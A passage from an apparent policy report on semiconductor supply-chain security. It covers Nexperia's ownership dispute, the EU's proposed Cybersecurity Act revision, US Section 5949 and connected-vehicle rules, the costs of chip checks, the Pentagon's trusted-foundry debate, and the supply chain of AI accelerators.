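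On 11 November the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to interfere with Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says that fines could reach €300 million, that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. A Chinese court, meanwhile, has frozen Nexperia's assets. A buyer's contract with Nexperia could therefore be enforceable in one country but not in the other.

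The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now asking investors about a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and become a minority shareholder in the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing to divide the company, and say its Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thought in November that the two parts could reunite (TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026)).

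Nexperia's revenue fell only about 1 percent in 2025, to $2.04 billion, but losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries led to one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The company is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers.

A careful buyer could have foreseen part of this. Wingtech was on the Entity List by the end of 2024, and asking about packaging sites would have revealed the dependence on Dongguan. Nexperia would have scored well on the CSIS criteria for its Dutch headquarters, but the buyer needed the ownership audit and the list of countries along the route to see that three governments could disrupt its supply.

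### Are judgments about countries only proxies?

Schneider and Sherman object to such judgments because facts about a chip's makers don't establish what is in the chip. Judging a country also means treating all its suppliers alike, so it can't separate a careful company from a careless one. And it can serve as cover for protectionism, as Kleinhans concedes when he writes that attention to origin "opens the door for geopolitics and protectionism".

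Some of the danger isn't in the chip when the buyer tests it. A microscope can't show whether a government will demand a signing key next year, or whether it has reason to attack the buyer. A country's laws, and the record of how it has used them, give some evidence about both. That evidence is weak, because a state may never use a legal power and may break its own laws, but no technical test gives better evidence about what a government will order in the future.

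How much the producing country's law matters depends on the part of the server. The electricity company's management controller accepts firmware signed by its vendor, so the law that governs the vendor matters for as long as the server runs. The company can reduce this dependence by choosing a controller that also requires the company's own signature on each update. A state that controlled the vendor would then have to get its malicious firmware past the company's reviewers as well. The status-light driver has no firmware and no connection to anything important, so the company need only consider whether exports might stop. It could prepare for that by buying a year's stock, which would cost very little.

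## Turning judgments about countries into purchasing rules

The electricity company can weigh the laws of three countries when it chooses a single network chip. A government that buys through thousands of purchasing officers, or wants every power company to take the same precautions, needs a rule that people can apply without studying foreign law. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which suppliers and products it covers, when it takes effect and who has to prove what.

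How the rule treats suppliers nobody has assessed is especially important for chips, because most boards contain parts from companies the buyer has never heard of.

| Design | Supplier that nobody has assessed | Who has to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved suppliers | May not sell | The supplier |
| List of banned suppliers | May sell | The government |
| Case-by-case review | May sell until the reviewer decides, or has to wait | Both |

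An approved list, such as the US Trusted Supplier Program's, gives the most protection but leaves the buyer with few choices. A banned list is easy to apply, but a banned company could sell through a new subsidiary, so these lists usually cover affiliates and successors. Case-by-case review can consider the product and its use, but it is slow, and reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same facts, as happened with Europe's 5G networks.

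### Europe's voluntary toolbox

In January 2020 the EU's member states and the European Commission agreed on a set of 5G security measures known as the toolbox. Each country was to assess its suppliers and restrict those with a high risk profile, excluding them from sensitive parts of the network where necessary. The assessment covered a supplier's links to a foreign government, its ownership, the laws of its home country, the quality of its products and the pressure a state could apply where those products were made.

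The toolbox was not binding. By June 2023, 24 of the 27 member states had adopted or were preparing powers to restrict suppliers, by the Commission's count, but only ten had used them. Sweden's regulator banned Huawei and ZTE from new 5G networks in October 2020. Germany did not reach an agreement with its operators until July 2024, when they committed to removing the two companies' components from their core networks by the end of 2026.

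This record shows that voluntary criteria did not produce a common policy. That supports a binding rule only if the underlying judgment about the suppliers is right, because the record doesn't show that countries without restrictions suffered more attacks.

### The Commission's proposal, step by step

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act (CSA2). It would make the toolbox's restrictions on high-risk suppliers mandatory for 5G networks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 European Commission proposes mandatory phase out* (2026). It would also create a similar procedure for the rest of the EU's 18 critical sectors, which include energy and transport (European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*).

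The procedure is about "non-technical risk". DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) explains this as the likelihood that a third country will exert a negative influence on the supplier. A chip with no known flaw can therefore carry a high non-technical risk. As originally proposed, the procedure had six steps:

1. **Risk assessment.** The Commission or at least three member states can request a coordinated assessment of a supply chain, covering its key assets, threats and vulnerabilities (Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026)).
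2. **Designation of a country.** The Commission can designate a country whose non-technical risks are "serious and structural", as A&O Shearman's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* describes the test. The law firm COBALT mentions vulnerability disclosure as one factor, which is relevant to China's two-day reporting rule.
3. **Identification of suppliers.** Companies established in that country, or controlled from it, can go on a list of high-risk suppliers. The Commission can also designate a supplier directly.
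4. **Selection of key assets.** The Commission decides which components matter most. The criteria include sensitive functions, the damage an attacker could do through a flaw, and excessive dependence on one supplier.
5. **Restrictions.** The Commission can require companies to disclose their suppliers, limit data transfers to certain countries, or ban high-risk suppliers' components from key assets.
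6. **Fines.** National authorities enforce the restrictions and can fine companies that ignore them.

The proposal is stricter on mobile networks. It already lists their key assets, and operators would have at most 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove listed suppliers' components. They could not install new ones in the meantime (VinciWorks' *Cybersecurity Act 2 and the Digital Networks Act*).

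Mondaq's *EU Commission proposes revised Cybersecurity Act to bolster EU cyber resilience* notes that the proposal's restrictions apply to components, so they can reach a chip inside another company's product. A board with a high-risk supplier's chip could be restricted even if the product carried a European brand. Outside telecoms, a ban would apply only after the Commission had selected the asset and adopted the restriction. In the electricity company's server, the Commission could plausibly select the management controller, but not the status-light driver.

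The European Commission argues that supply-chain security now involves foreign interference and dependency as well as technical security. It also says that testing bodies could not certify products from the suppliers that mobile networks must phase out, so passing technical tests would not get a supplier off the phase-out list. This approach reverses the Lawfare group's preference for analytic evidence. The reversal is easier to justify for products that accept updates than for simple parts.

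### What the member states have changed

The proposal will not become law until Parliament and the member states, meeting in the Council, agree on a text. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), from May, records that member states supported the general aims but wanted clearer methods for identifying key assets and high-risk suppliers. Several entered reservations about the supplier mechanism, and several asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis. The Czech parliament also sent a formal objection that month (Parliament of the Czech Republic's *Cover note* (2026)).

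By September governments were proposing a more flexible deadline than 36 months, which would take account of the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). In late November they agreed to drop the designation of countries, according to a Politico report cited by Le Monde Informatique and by Kitson (2026) in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. The governments feared economic retaliation from China. Parliament could still try to restore the designation in negotiations.

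Without the power to designate countries, regulators would assess individual companies and consider risks from foreign countries as part of each sector's assessment. Kitson reports that they would keep the power to ban or remove equipment. Huawei's position may therefore change little, since governments have studied it for years. The change matters more for obscure chipmakers, because designating a country would have let the Commission deal with all its suppliers in one procedure. A list of companies will probably include the big equipment brands long before the maker of a $2 power controller.

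### Section 5949

The US Congress skipped the assessment stage for three chipmakers by naming them in a statute. Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 covers SMIC, China's largest foundry, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips these companies designed, produced or provided. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce can add companies they find are owned by, controlled by or "otherwise connected to" the government of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other country the Commerce Secretary designates.

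The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) describes how the ban would work. The council, which writes federal purchasing rules, published this proposal in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. The statute sets the ban's starting date, but the final rule could change the duties below.

Before bidding, a company has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its chips. If it doesn't know where they came from, it has to ask its direct suppliers to investigate and certify the answer, and they may have to ask their own suppliers. The company does not need an independent audit, and it can rely on such a certificate in good faith unless it finds a discrepancy or has reason to doubt it. The council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, a list of all the parts in a product, but decided against it for now because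 of the cost and how the industry currently uses such lists.

If a contractor later finds or suspects a banned chip, it must report this within 72 hours, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. Companies that report a banned chip in someone else's product are protected from civil liability. If the chip is in their own product, they are protected only if they also make a documented effort to find and remove banned chips. This protection is sensible because a company that expects to be punished for finding a banned chip has a reason not to look.

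The ban applies even to the smallest purchases, but it has several exceptions. Agencies can keep equipment they already own and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028. An agency head can also grant renewable waivers of up to two years if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the purchase would not compromise critical national security interests.

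The ban is broader for critical systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. For example, an agency could not buy a drone's control station if the drone contained a banned chip, even if the station itself did not. This broader ban does not stop contractors from using banned chips in their own operations, as National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips Unpacking Proposed Section 5949 Supply Chain Ban* points out.

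The council estimates the cost at $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. It expects a main contractor to spend about 12 hours on its inquiry and a supplier about four hours on one product. In four hours, a supplier can send emails and read the replies, but can't trace a chip through several distributors.

The estimate also seems to contain a mistake. The council assumes that 5 percent of the companies making inquiries will find banned chips, but its figure of 2,295 companies is 5 percent of the 45,900 main contractors alone. Including the 229,500 suppliers would raise it to 13,770. At the council's average of $50,000 per company, replacing products would then cost about $690 million in the first year instead of $115 million.

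### Connected vehicles

The US Commerce Department finalised a rule on connected vehicles in January 2025 that restricts suppliers by their ties to a country instead of by name. It covers any supplier owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of China or Russia. The rule bans these suppliers' software for communications or automated driving in passenger cars from model year 2027. It also bans their hardware for the cars' external communications from model year 2030.

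A company incorporated in China falls under Chinese jurisdiction even if its parent is American, so the test doesn't depend only on where the headquarters is. But the rule covers fewer parts than Section 5949. It includes a modem or a programmable chip that enables the car's communications and generally excludes simple parts such as diodes, whereas a diode counts as a semiconductor under Section 5949.

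Importers and carmakers must file declarations of conformity and keep records of their checks for ten years. The department had proposed that they also submit bills of materials, but dropped the requirement after industry objected. Like Section 5949, the rule therefore depends far more on what companies say about their suppliers than on evidence from the hardware.

### A board with unnamed suppliers

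Suppose the electricity company, which is in the EU, wants a controller board for switches in its substations. The parts list names the makers of 37 of the board's 40 chips, but gives only a distributor's part numbers for the other three. The board's manufacturer also offers it to a US agency and sells a version with a modem to carmakers.

| Rule | What somebody has to find out | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
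| EU proposal, board is not a key asset | Nothing | The company can still install the board |
| EU proposal, board is a key asset under disclosure and ban | Who made and supplied the components, and whether any is high-risk | The company fails to make a complete disclosure, whoever made the chips |
| Section 5949 | Whether a banned company designed, made or provided any of the chips | The seller has no sound basis for its certificate, and has to disclose any suspicion |
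| Connected-vehicle rule, for the car version | Whether the communications hardware has a prohibited link to China or Russia | The importer cannot support its declaration, and has to replace the part or seek an authorisation |

Under the EU proposal, lacking the information could itself be a breach, because the information must be complete and up to date when an authority demands it (Gleiss Lutz). Section 5949 is less clear about a supplier that refuses to answer. The seller must either certify that the board contains no banned chips or disclose products that it knows or suspects contain them. An unexplained refusal may be reason for suspicion. The agency would then decide whether an exception applied, whether to seek a waiver or to buy from someone else.

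A chip's brand may not show who manufactured it. Section 5949 would ban a chip designed by a German company if SMIC manufactured it. The electricity company should therefore ask the board's maker for each chip's designer, foundry and packaging plant. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) advises suppliers to prepare for customers' questions about high-risk designation, so they may already have answers.

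If the distributor will not say who made the three chips, a laboratory can open one of each and look for the designer's markings and signs of the manufacturing process. The next batch may come from another source, so the contract should require notice of any change.

The certificates for the other 37 chips can also be wrong. If, for illustration, each had a 1 percent chance of naming the wrong source, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be about 31 percent (1 − 0.99^37). The company should therefore check the certificates for the most important chips itself. It could accept an unidentified chip that drives a status light but refuse one that can rewrite firmware.

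### Does the headquarters matter more than the factory?

Huawei's representatives have often pointed out that its European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, also manufacture in China. Likewise, TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has a foundry in Nanjing. Section 5949 does not ban the chips made there, even though Chinese authorities have power over the site and its staff.

Defenders of a headquarters test can argue that the parent company usually controls the signing keys and updates, but the factory's location matters more for tampering during manufacture. The connected-vehicle rule handles this better because it also covers local subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export-control rule, also uses a headquarters test but adds checks on direct and indirect ownership.

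### Is it protectionism?

A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the EU plan lacked a factual basis, politicised cybersecurity and violated market principles (MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026)). Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei* quotes another statement, which said Chinese companies had never endangered Europe's national security. Kitson reports that the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the decision to drop the designation of countries. The ministry speaks for the state whose influence is at issue, and the chamber represents companies that would lose sales.

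The other side has interests too. The EU is home to Ericsson and Nokia, which would gain from Huawei's removal, and the United States wants to build up its own chip industry. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, opposed dropping the designation partly because failing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's geopolitical influence. This foreign-policy argument is not evidence that any product is unsafe.

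A supplier's clean record doesn't show what its government could order it to do later. But a rule is easier to defend as a security measure if it covers only parts that could do harm. Section 5949 covers diodes, which is hard to justify by the risk of a backdoor. The FAR Council also cites the risk of supply disruptions, which applies to simple parts too, as the Nexperia shortage showed.

### Who pays?

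The chief executives of 17 European telecom operators warned that removing high-risk equipment could use up money for 5G and 6G networks and disrupt service. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, publicised their statement. The operators and the Chinese state both have a stake in the outcome, but the cost is real because operators have to integrate and test the new equipment as well as buy it.

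American business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, made similar objections to Section 5949 in 2022. Its sponsors, Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn, agreed to a five-year delay. The exemption for equipment already in use reduces the cost further, since agencies can replace that equipment at the end of its normal life, but any danger in it remains for years. The more flexible EU deadline would involve the same trade-off. A sensible compromise would be to start by removing equipment that accepts remote updates.

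### Can a supplier answer back?

Designating a whole country gives a careful company there little chance to clear itself, because the company cannot change its government's laws. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, supports action on non-technical risks but asks for a clearer and more predictable procedure. The association has a stake in the outcome, because its members would have to follow the rules and some could end up on the list, but EU member states raised similar concerns in the Council.

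Governments can reply that they often cannot publish intelligence about a supplier, and that suppliers can go to court. Huawei challenged Sweden's ban, and Swedish courts rejected its case in 2021 and 2022. American courts have upheld laws in which Congress named Kaspersky and Huawei, but they examined whether Congress had unconstitutionally punished the companies, not whether their products were dangerous.

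The EU's governments now prefer to assess companies individually, which should give a supplier specific findings to answer, such as who owns it or who can sign its firmware. The electricity company can do the same in its own purchasing by telling a rejected supplier which requirement it failed, accepting new evidence, and reviewing the decision when the supplier's ownership or the law changes.

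## Choosing a mix of checks that the buyer can afford

Purchasing rules can exclude some suppliers, but the buyer still has to decide how much to spend on checking the rest. Laboratories and auditors seldom publish prices, so the figures marked "est." below are rough estimates.

| | Technical assurance | Supplier audit | Legal environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Inspection machines cost millions of dollars. Hiring a laboratory for one chip type: $100,000 to $1 million (est.) | A written inquiry takes a main contractor about 12 hours (US government estimate). A full audit: $50,000 to $500,000 (est.) | $5,000 to $50,000 per country (est.) |
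| Cost per extra chip | Almost nothing for attestation, the whole chip for microscope inspection | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Time | Seconds for attestation, weeks to years for microscope inspection | Weeks to months (est.) | Days to weeks (est.) |
| Access needed | The chip, and often its layout or RTL | Sites, records and staff | Published law, and a list of where the work takes place |
| Skills | Chip design, microscopy, formal verification | Auditing, with experience of chip production | Knowledge of the country's law and how courts apply it |
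| Goes stale when | The masks, factory or firmware change | The owner, managers, sites or subcontractors change | A law changes or a political dispute begins |
| Can miss | A state that later orders a malicious update, an insider who steals keys | A state that gives secret orders, a hidden owner, an insider with a well-disguised Trojan | Counterfeiters, insiders, foreign states that intercept shipments |

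One legal assessment covers every supplier in a country, and one audit covers much of what a supplier makes, but an inspection covers only one version of one chip. Starting with the cheapest checks therefore makes sense. If five companies compete for an order, the buyer might pay $10,000 per company for a legal and ownership review, $100,000 for an audit and $500,000 for an inspection. Running all three checks on all five companies would cost $3.05 million. If the reviews eliminate three companies and the audits one more, the total falls to $750,000. This approach could eliminate a company with a sound chip on weak evidence, so the early rounds should reject only companies that fail a written requirement.

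The cost of securing a factory is much less certain. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports estimates from $200 million to $5 billion for a commercial chip factory to add the procedures that classified work requires. Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, led a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities. The panel did not find these estimates credible without supporting analysis.

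### How volume changes the choice

The fixed cost of a programme of checks is spread over all the chips it covers. A hypothetical $5 million programme would add $5,000 to the cost of each chip if it covered 1,000 chips, but $50 if it covered 100,000.

Even so, the smaller order may be the better candidate for the programme. An extra $5,000 raises the price of a $1 million missile by 0.5 percent, while an extra $50 raises the price of a $500 controller by 10 percent, which could wipe out the maker's profit. The buyer can also compare the programme's cost with the loss it might prevent. If a compromised chip would cause $1 billion of damage, a $5 million programme must lower the probability of that damage by at least 0.5 percentage points to be worth the money. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, but the buyer can at least rule out a programme that costs more than it could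 possibly save.

The buyer pays F again for each type of chip. If a board has 40 types of chip and checking each type costs $5 million, the total is $200 million, or $2,000 per board even across 100,000 boards. Few buyers can afford thorough checks on more than a handful of parts.

Small orders also make random sampling harder. If 1 percent of the chips are altered, a laboratory would have to open 258 chips from an order of 1,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip, but only 298 from an order of 100,000. An agency with a small order should therefore have only a few chips opened, to check for changes in the masks.

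Buyers of the same part can share the fixed cost. Ten companies that each buy 100,000 chips would pay $5 per chip for the $5 million programme. Aspen Institute's *Supply Chain Security* supports a proposal for three independent US centres to test networking equipment, industrial control systems and open-source software, and to publish the results where appropriate and lawful. The centre for industrial control systems would be especially useful to companies in the electricity sector, which often buy similar parts but can't each afford their own laboratory.

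### When checks reinforce each other

If two checks each miss 20 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, both miss only 4 percent (0.20 × 0.20). In practice, something will often defeat both. If state coercion does so in 10 percent of attacks, and the two checks fail independently in the rest, the joint miss rate is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6 percent

A third check with the same weakness would reduce this only to 10.7 percent, and no number of such checks could bring it below 10 percent. Halving the share of attacks in which coercion defeats both checks would reduce the joint miss rate to 8.8 percent without a third check. Buyers should therefore look for causes that their checks have in common, such as these:

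- The state that controls the supplier also controls the laboratory or the auditor.
- The foundry supplies both the layout file for the inspection and the records for the audit.
- Every reference chip comes from the same altered masks as the delivery.
- The specification permits the backdoor, so the proof and the tests both accept it.
- Someone swaps the chips after all the checks.

Some of the remedies are cheap, such as using a laboratory in another country.

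Two checks that cover different stages can together miss fewer attacks than two independent checks. Suppose 60 percent of attacks happen during design and 40 percent during manufacture. A design review finds 80 percent of the design attacks but no manufacturing attacks, and a microscope comparison finds 80 percent of the manufacturing attacks but no design attacks. The review alone misses 52 percent of all attacks, and the comparison alone misses 68 percent. Together they miss 20 percent, whereas independent checks with those miss rates would miss about 35 percent. If the buyer spent the review's budget on a second microscope comparison instead, every design attack would go undetected.

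### Trusted factories or measured chips

The US military has spent years debating whether to buy chips from vetted factories or to use ordinary factories and check their work. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) traces the vetted-factory approach to 2003, when Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called for secure access to chips for weapons and intelligence systems. The Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program the next year, and the Pentagon later signed a ten-year contract with IBM.

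IBM then left chip manufacturing. According to Coleman, it paid GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned foundry, $1.5 billion to take over the business. In 2018 GlobalFoundries put its 7 nm process on hold. After that, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make such chips, and Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* notes that neither TSMC nor Intel belonged to the programme. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's small, unusual orders have very little influence on the commercial market. The National Academies concluded that neither the Pentagon nor its contractors could maintain a leading-edge factory of their own.

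The Potomac Institute recommended split manufacturing, in which a secure government plant finishes wafers from a commercial foundry. The Pentagon's research office wanted to rely on measurement instead. The Department of Defense's *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (2019) presents the office's case that data, rather than secure perimeters, should determine how much the military trusts a chip from any factory. The office called this "zero trust", a term from computer networking, where no user or device gets access without verification. In May 2020 one of the office's directors told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed (DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022)).

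The replacement was "quantifiable assurance". Chip factories already record each production step in detail to find faults, and independent reviewers would search those records for signs of tampering, such as an unexplained delay that might have given someone time to alter a batch.

*Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a paper from the defence trade association NDIA, calls the zero-trust approach immature and its costs and effectiveness unknown. Two of the paper's principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which benefited from the older model, but its main objection is still a good one. A computer network can cut off a suspect device within seconds and reroute its traffic, while a chip buyer often has no second supplier and can't quickly replace chips already in use.

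The Pentagon missed a January 2021 deadline for setting the standards, and the NSA declined to help lead the work because it couldn't expand its capacity in time. In April 2022 a senior official told the inspector general that the Pentagon could not plan a transition until the method had proved effective, and that nobody had yet evaluated its effect on programme costs. A congressional committee worried that this condition could not be met, since no security model can be proved, and ordered the review that Coleman led. The committee had already said it thought quantifiable assurance was more viable in the long run.

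### What the trials found

Coleman's panel examined a pilot project that collected data on three military chips, two from BAE and one from Raytheon, which Intel and GlobalFoundries made. The designers and foundries delivered the data the government requested, and they already recorded all of it except the country of origin. Reviewers found inconsistencies and some vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed.

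The data arrived in different formats, however, and reviewers found the amount daunting to analyze. Confidentiality agreements also made the data hard to share. The pilot tested a draft standard and a cloud-based design system, so it didn't establish how many Trojans the data would reveal. It also stopped before packaging and left out standard commercial chips, which make up the vast majority of the military's chips.

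An earlier programme for military GPS receivers used a similar approach on a real product. It needed a manufacturing process that no accredited supplier offered at the time, and getting access to one took more than two years. The designers left the military functions out of the chip until after manufacture, so the State Department ruled that the chips, as made, did not fall under the arms-export rules. This gave the programme access to a commercial foundry. But confidentiality agreements and disputes over data rights kept some critical licensed blocks out of the files given to government reviewers, who could not rebuild and independently verify the whole design as a result. An agency commissioning a chip should obtain the right to inspect such blocks before it signs the licence.

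The panel concluded that choosing between vetted factories and measurement was a "false dichotomy". Vetted factories protect classified designs, but the programme relies on the assumption that good commercial practice will keep the chips free of tampering. Measurement tests that assumption, but it can't satisfy rules that only people with security clearance may see a design. The panel also thought the factory's age should affect the choice. New factories are highly automated and produce a lot of data, so extra human controls would be costly and add little. Old factories without automation produce too little data for measurement to help much.

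The panel considered mask-making and wafer production the least vulnerable stages at leading-edge factories. It wanted more spending on design, packaging, testing and programming, where the military faces more risk and has more influence. This agrees with the two earlier rankings that put designers first. But the panel may have been too confident about manufacture, because production data can look normal even if someone altered the layout file before it reached the factory.

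### Current policy

The Pentagon now combines the two approaches. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires custom chips for critical systems to come from an accredited supplier. If none is available, the head of the military department or agency can approve another source. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets programmes use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", approved risk-based methods or a combination of these, though custom chips should still come from accredited suppliers when available. The policy also counts using an accredited supplier as a factor in evidence-based assurance, so "evidence-based" does not necessarily mean that anyone has examined the chip.

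The government also continues to pay for secure factories. GlobalFoundries has received a third ten-year contract, worth $3.1 billion (I-Connect007, *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*). A $3 billion programme called Secure Enclave covers more advanced chips (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). If it produced one million chips, that would come to $3,000 each, which few private buyers would pay. A separate pilot paid Nvidia and others to make test chips with Intel's advanced 18A process (James, 2026, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*). It ended in July 2026, and its customers can move to Secure Enclave for larger runs, according to *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave* (Smith, 2026). The Pentagon also plans contracts worth up to $500 million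 in total with several foundries in the United States (Jamison, 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*).

### Two buyers and their budgets

Two examples with invented budgets show how much buyers' choices can differ. A defence agency needs 1,000 custom chips for a radar and will spend $5 million on checks. A company that makes controllers for the electricity grid builds 100,000 a year, each with 40 standard chips, and can spend $400,000 on checks.

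| Check | Defence agency | Grid equipment maker |
|---|---|---|
| Design review, proofs and equivalence checks | $2 million | None: no access to the design |
| Microscope comparison of three chips with the layout | $1 million | None |
| Tests on incoming chips | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Supplier audits | $800,000 | $80,000, as a share of joint audits |
| Key loading, identity checks and custody | $700,000 | $120,000 |
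| Legal assessment | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Following up problems | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $5 million | $400,000 |
| Cost per custom chip or controller | $5,000 | $4 |

The agency spends most on the design because it can demand the files and correct mistakes before manufacture. It should use an accredited foundry if one has a suitable process, mainly to keep the design secret. A single production run will probably yield more than 1,000 chips, so spare samples cost little compared with the laboratory's time. The three opened chips should come from different wafers. If no laboratory can show that it can inspect chips from the same process, the agency could spend that $1 million on hiding sensitive functions from the foundry, as the GPS programme did.

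The grid equipment maker should spend most of its budget on the few chips that can do serious harm, which might be the processor, the network chip and the flash memory that holds the firmware. On the production line, it can request attestation from the chips that support it. It can also test samples from each batch and join other manufacturers in auditing the vendors. The legal assessment should concentrate on companies that can sign firmware updates. For the other 37 chips, buying from authorised distributors and doing basic tests will have to be enough, because tracing them all to their origins would be unrealistic. GAO (2025) reports that even the Pentagon has little insight into the vast majority of its more than 200,000 suppliers.

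The choice of checks also depends on who pays for them. Schumacher's paper for CSIS observes that a government can compensate suppliers for tighter control, while high-volume commercial customers may refuse to pay extra. A large electricity company could, however, require stronger checks in its tenders and accept a higher price.

### When no check is feasible

The grid equipment maker still has no good evidence about Trojans inside its processor. Its remaining options are to limit the harm a bad chip could do or to avoid using the chip. It should decide early, because compromised hardware is especially costly to fix in long-lived infrastructure, according to the Aspen Institute.

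Buying from a second supplier protects against shortages and can limit the damage from tampering. Suppose each supplier independently has a 2 percent chance of delivering compromised chips. If the company buys from only one, there is a 2 percent chance that every controller is affected. If it buys half from each, that chance falls to 0.04 percent, but the chance that at least half are affected rises to almost 4 percent. Splitting the order therefore helps if the grid can run on half its controllers, but hurts if a single compromised controller could reveal a secret they all share. The suppliers must also be separate, since two brands may use the same foundry or licensed block.

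Finding a replacement takes time because engineers have to test it and may have to redesign the board. The buyer should do this work before it needs the replacement. A US executive order of July 2026 directs the Pentagon to require alternative sources for some materials and components that come from "unreliable foreign suppliers", but most of its broader requirements on contractors will wait for further rules (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials*).

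For the most dangerous actions, a buyer can require chips from different suppliers to agree. For example, a circuit breaker could be designed to open only if at least two of three controllers agree. At the same 2 percent risk per supplier, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.12 percent. The component that counts the votes must be simple enough to verify, because an attacker who compromised it could bypass this protection.

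Engineers can **isolate the chip** behind a filter that passes only the commands it needs, or a one-way link that lets measurements out but no instructions in. They can also encrypt data before it reaches the chip. NDIA suggests more separation where buyers can see less of the supply chain. Isolation works well against a Trojan that needs an outside signal or sends data to an attacker, if the chip has no hidden radio. But a Trojan with a timer can still stop the chip, so the controller also needs a safe state, such as leaving the breaker as it is until a technician arrives.

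The equipment maker can limit the risk from a chip vendor's updates by requiring its own signature as well as the vendor's, testing each update on a few controllers and waiting before installing it everywhere. With 100,000 controllers in service, starting with 1 percent would put only 1,000 at risk. The delay may not reveal harmful code that stays inactive for months, and it gives attackers more time to use the flaw that the update fixes. Urgent repairs therefore need a faster route that still requires both signatures.

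**The buyer can leave some chips out.** A controller that doesn't need wireless access shouldn't have a radio chip. A mechanical switch or a simple fixed-function circuit may do the same job as a programmable chip and leave far less to check. If a function requires a chip that the buyer can neither verify nor safely isolate, and the possible damage is unacceptable, the buyer should drop the function or keep a person in charge of it.

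## Applying the checks to AI accelerators and data centres

The grid equipment maker could put a doubtful chip behind a filter or do without it. An AI company has fewer options. It needs AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, which must constantly exchange data with one another. A single order can include 100,000 accelerators, each costing tens of thousands of dollars.

### From design to rack

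Nvidia's B300, which began shipping in 2025, is a typical accelerator. Its package holds two large pieces of silicon, called dies, with 208 billion transistors between them, and eight stacks of memory. Nvidia's main system for it, the GB300 NVL72, links 72 accelerators in one rack, so 100,000 accelerators fill about 1,400 racks.

| Stage | Main companies | Main locations |
|---|---|---|
| Design and accelerator firmware | Nvidia, with design tools from Synopsys and Cadence | United States, Israel |
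| Processor dies | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| Memory stacks | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Packaging | TSMC, with substrates (the plates under the chips) from suppliers such as Ibiden | Taiwan, Japan |
| Final testing | King Yuan Electronics | Taiwan |
| Boards and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |
| Management controller | Aspeed | Taiwan |
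| Management firmware | The server maker, Nvidia or American Megatrends (AMI), often starting from the open-source OpenBMC | Taiwan, United States |

TSMC also makes the rack's central processors and Aspeed's controller chips, so one foundry produces most of the logic in the system. Making the dies in the United States does not remove the dependence on Taiwan. When TSMC began producing wafers for this generation in Arizona in October 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

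Each memory stack has a die at the bottom that controls the memory above it, and everything the model stores there passes through that die. The die's layout belongs to the memory maker, so even a buyer who obtained Nvidia's layout could not use it to check the memory.

### What a compromised accelerator could do

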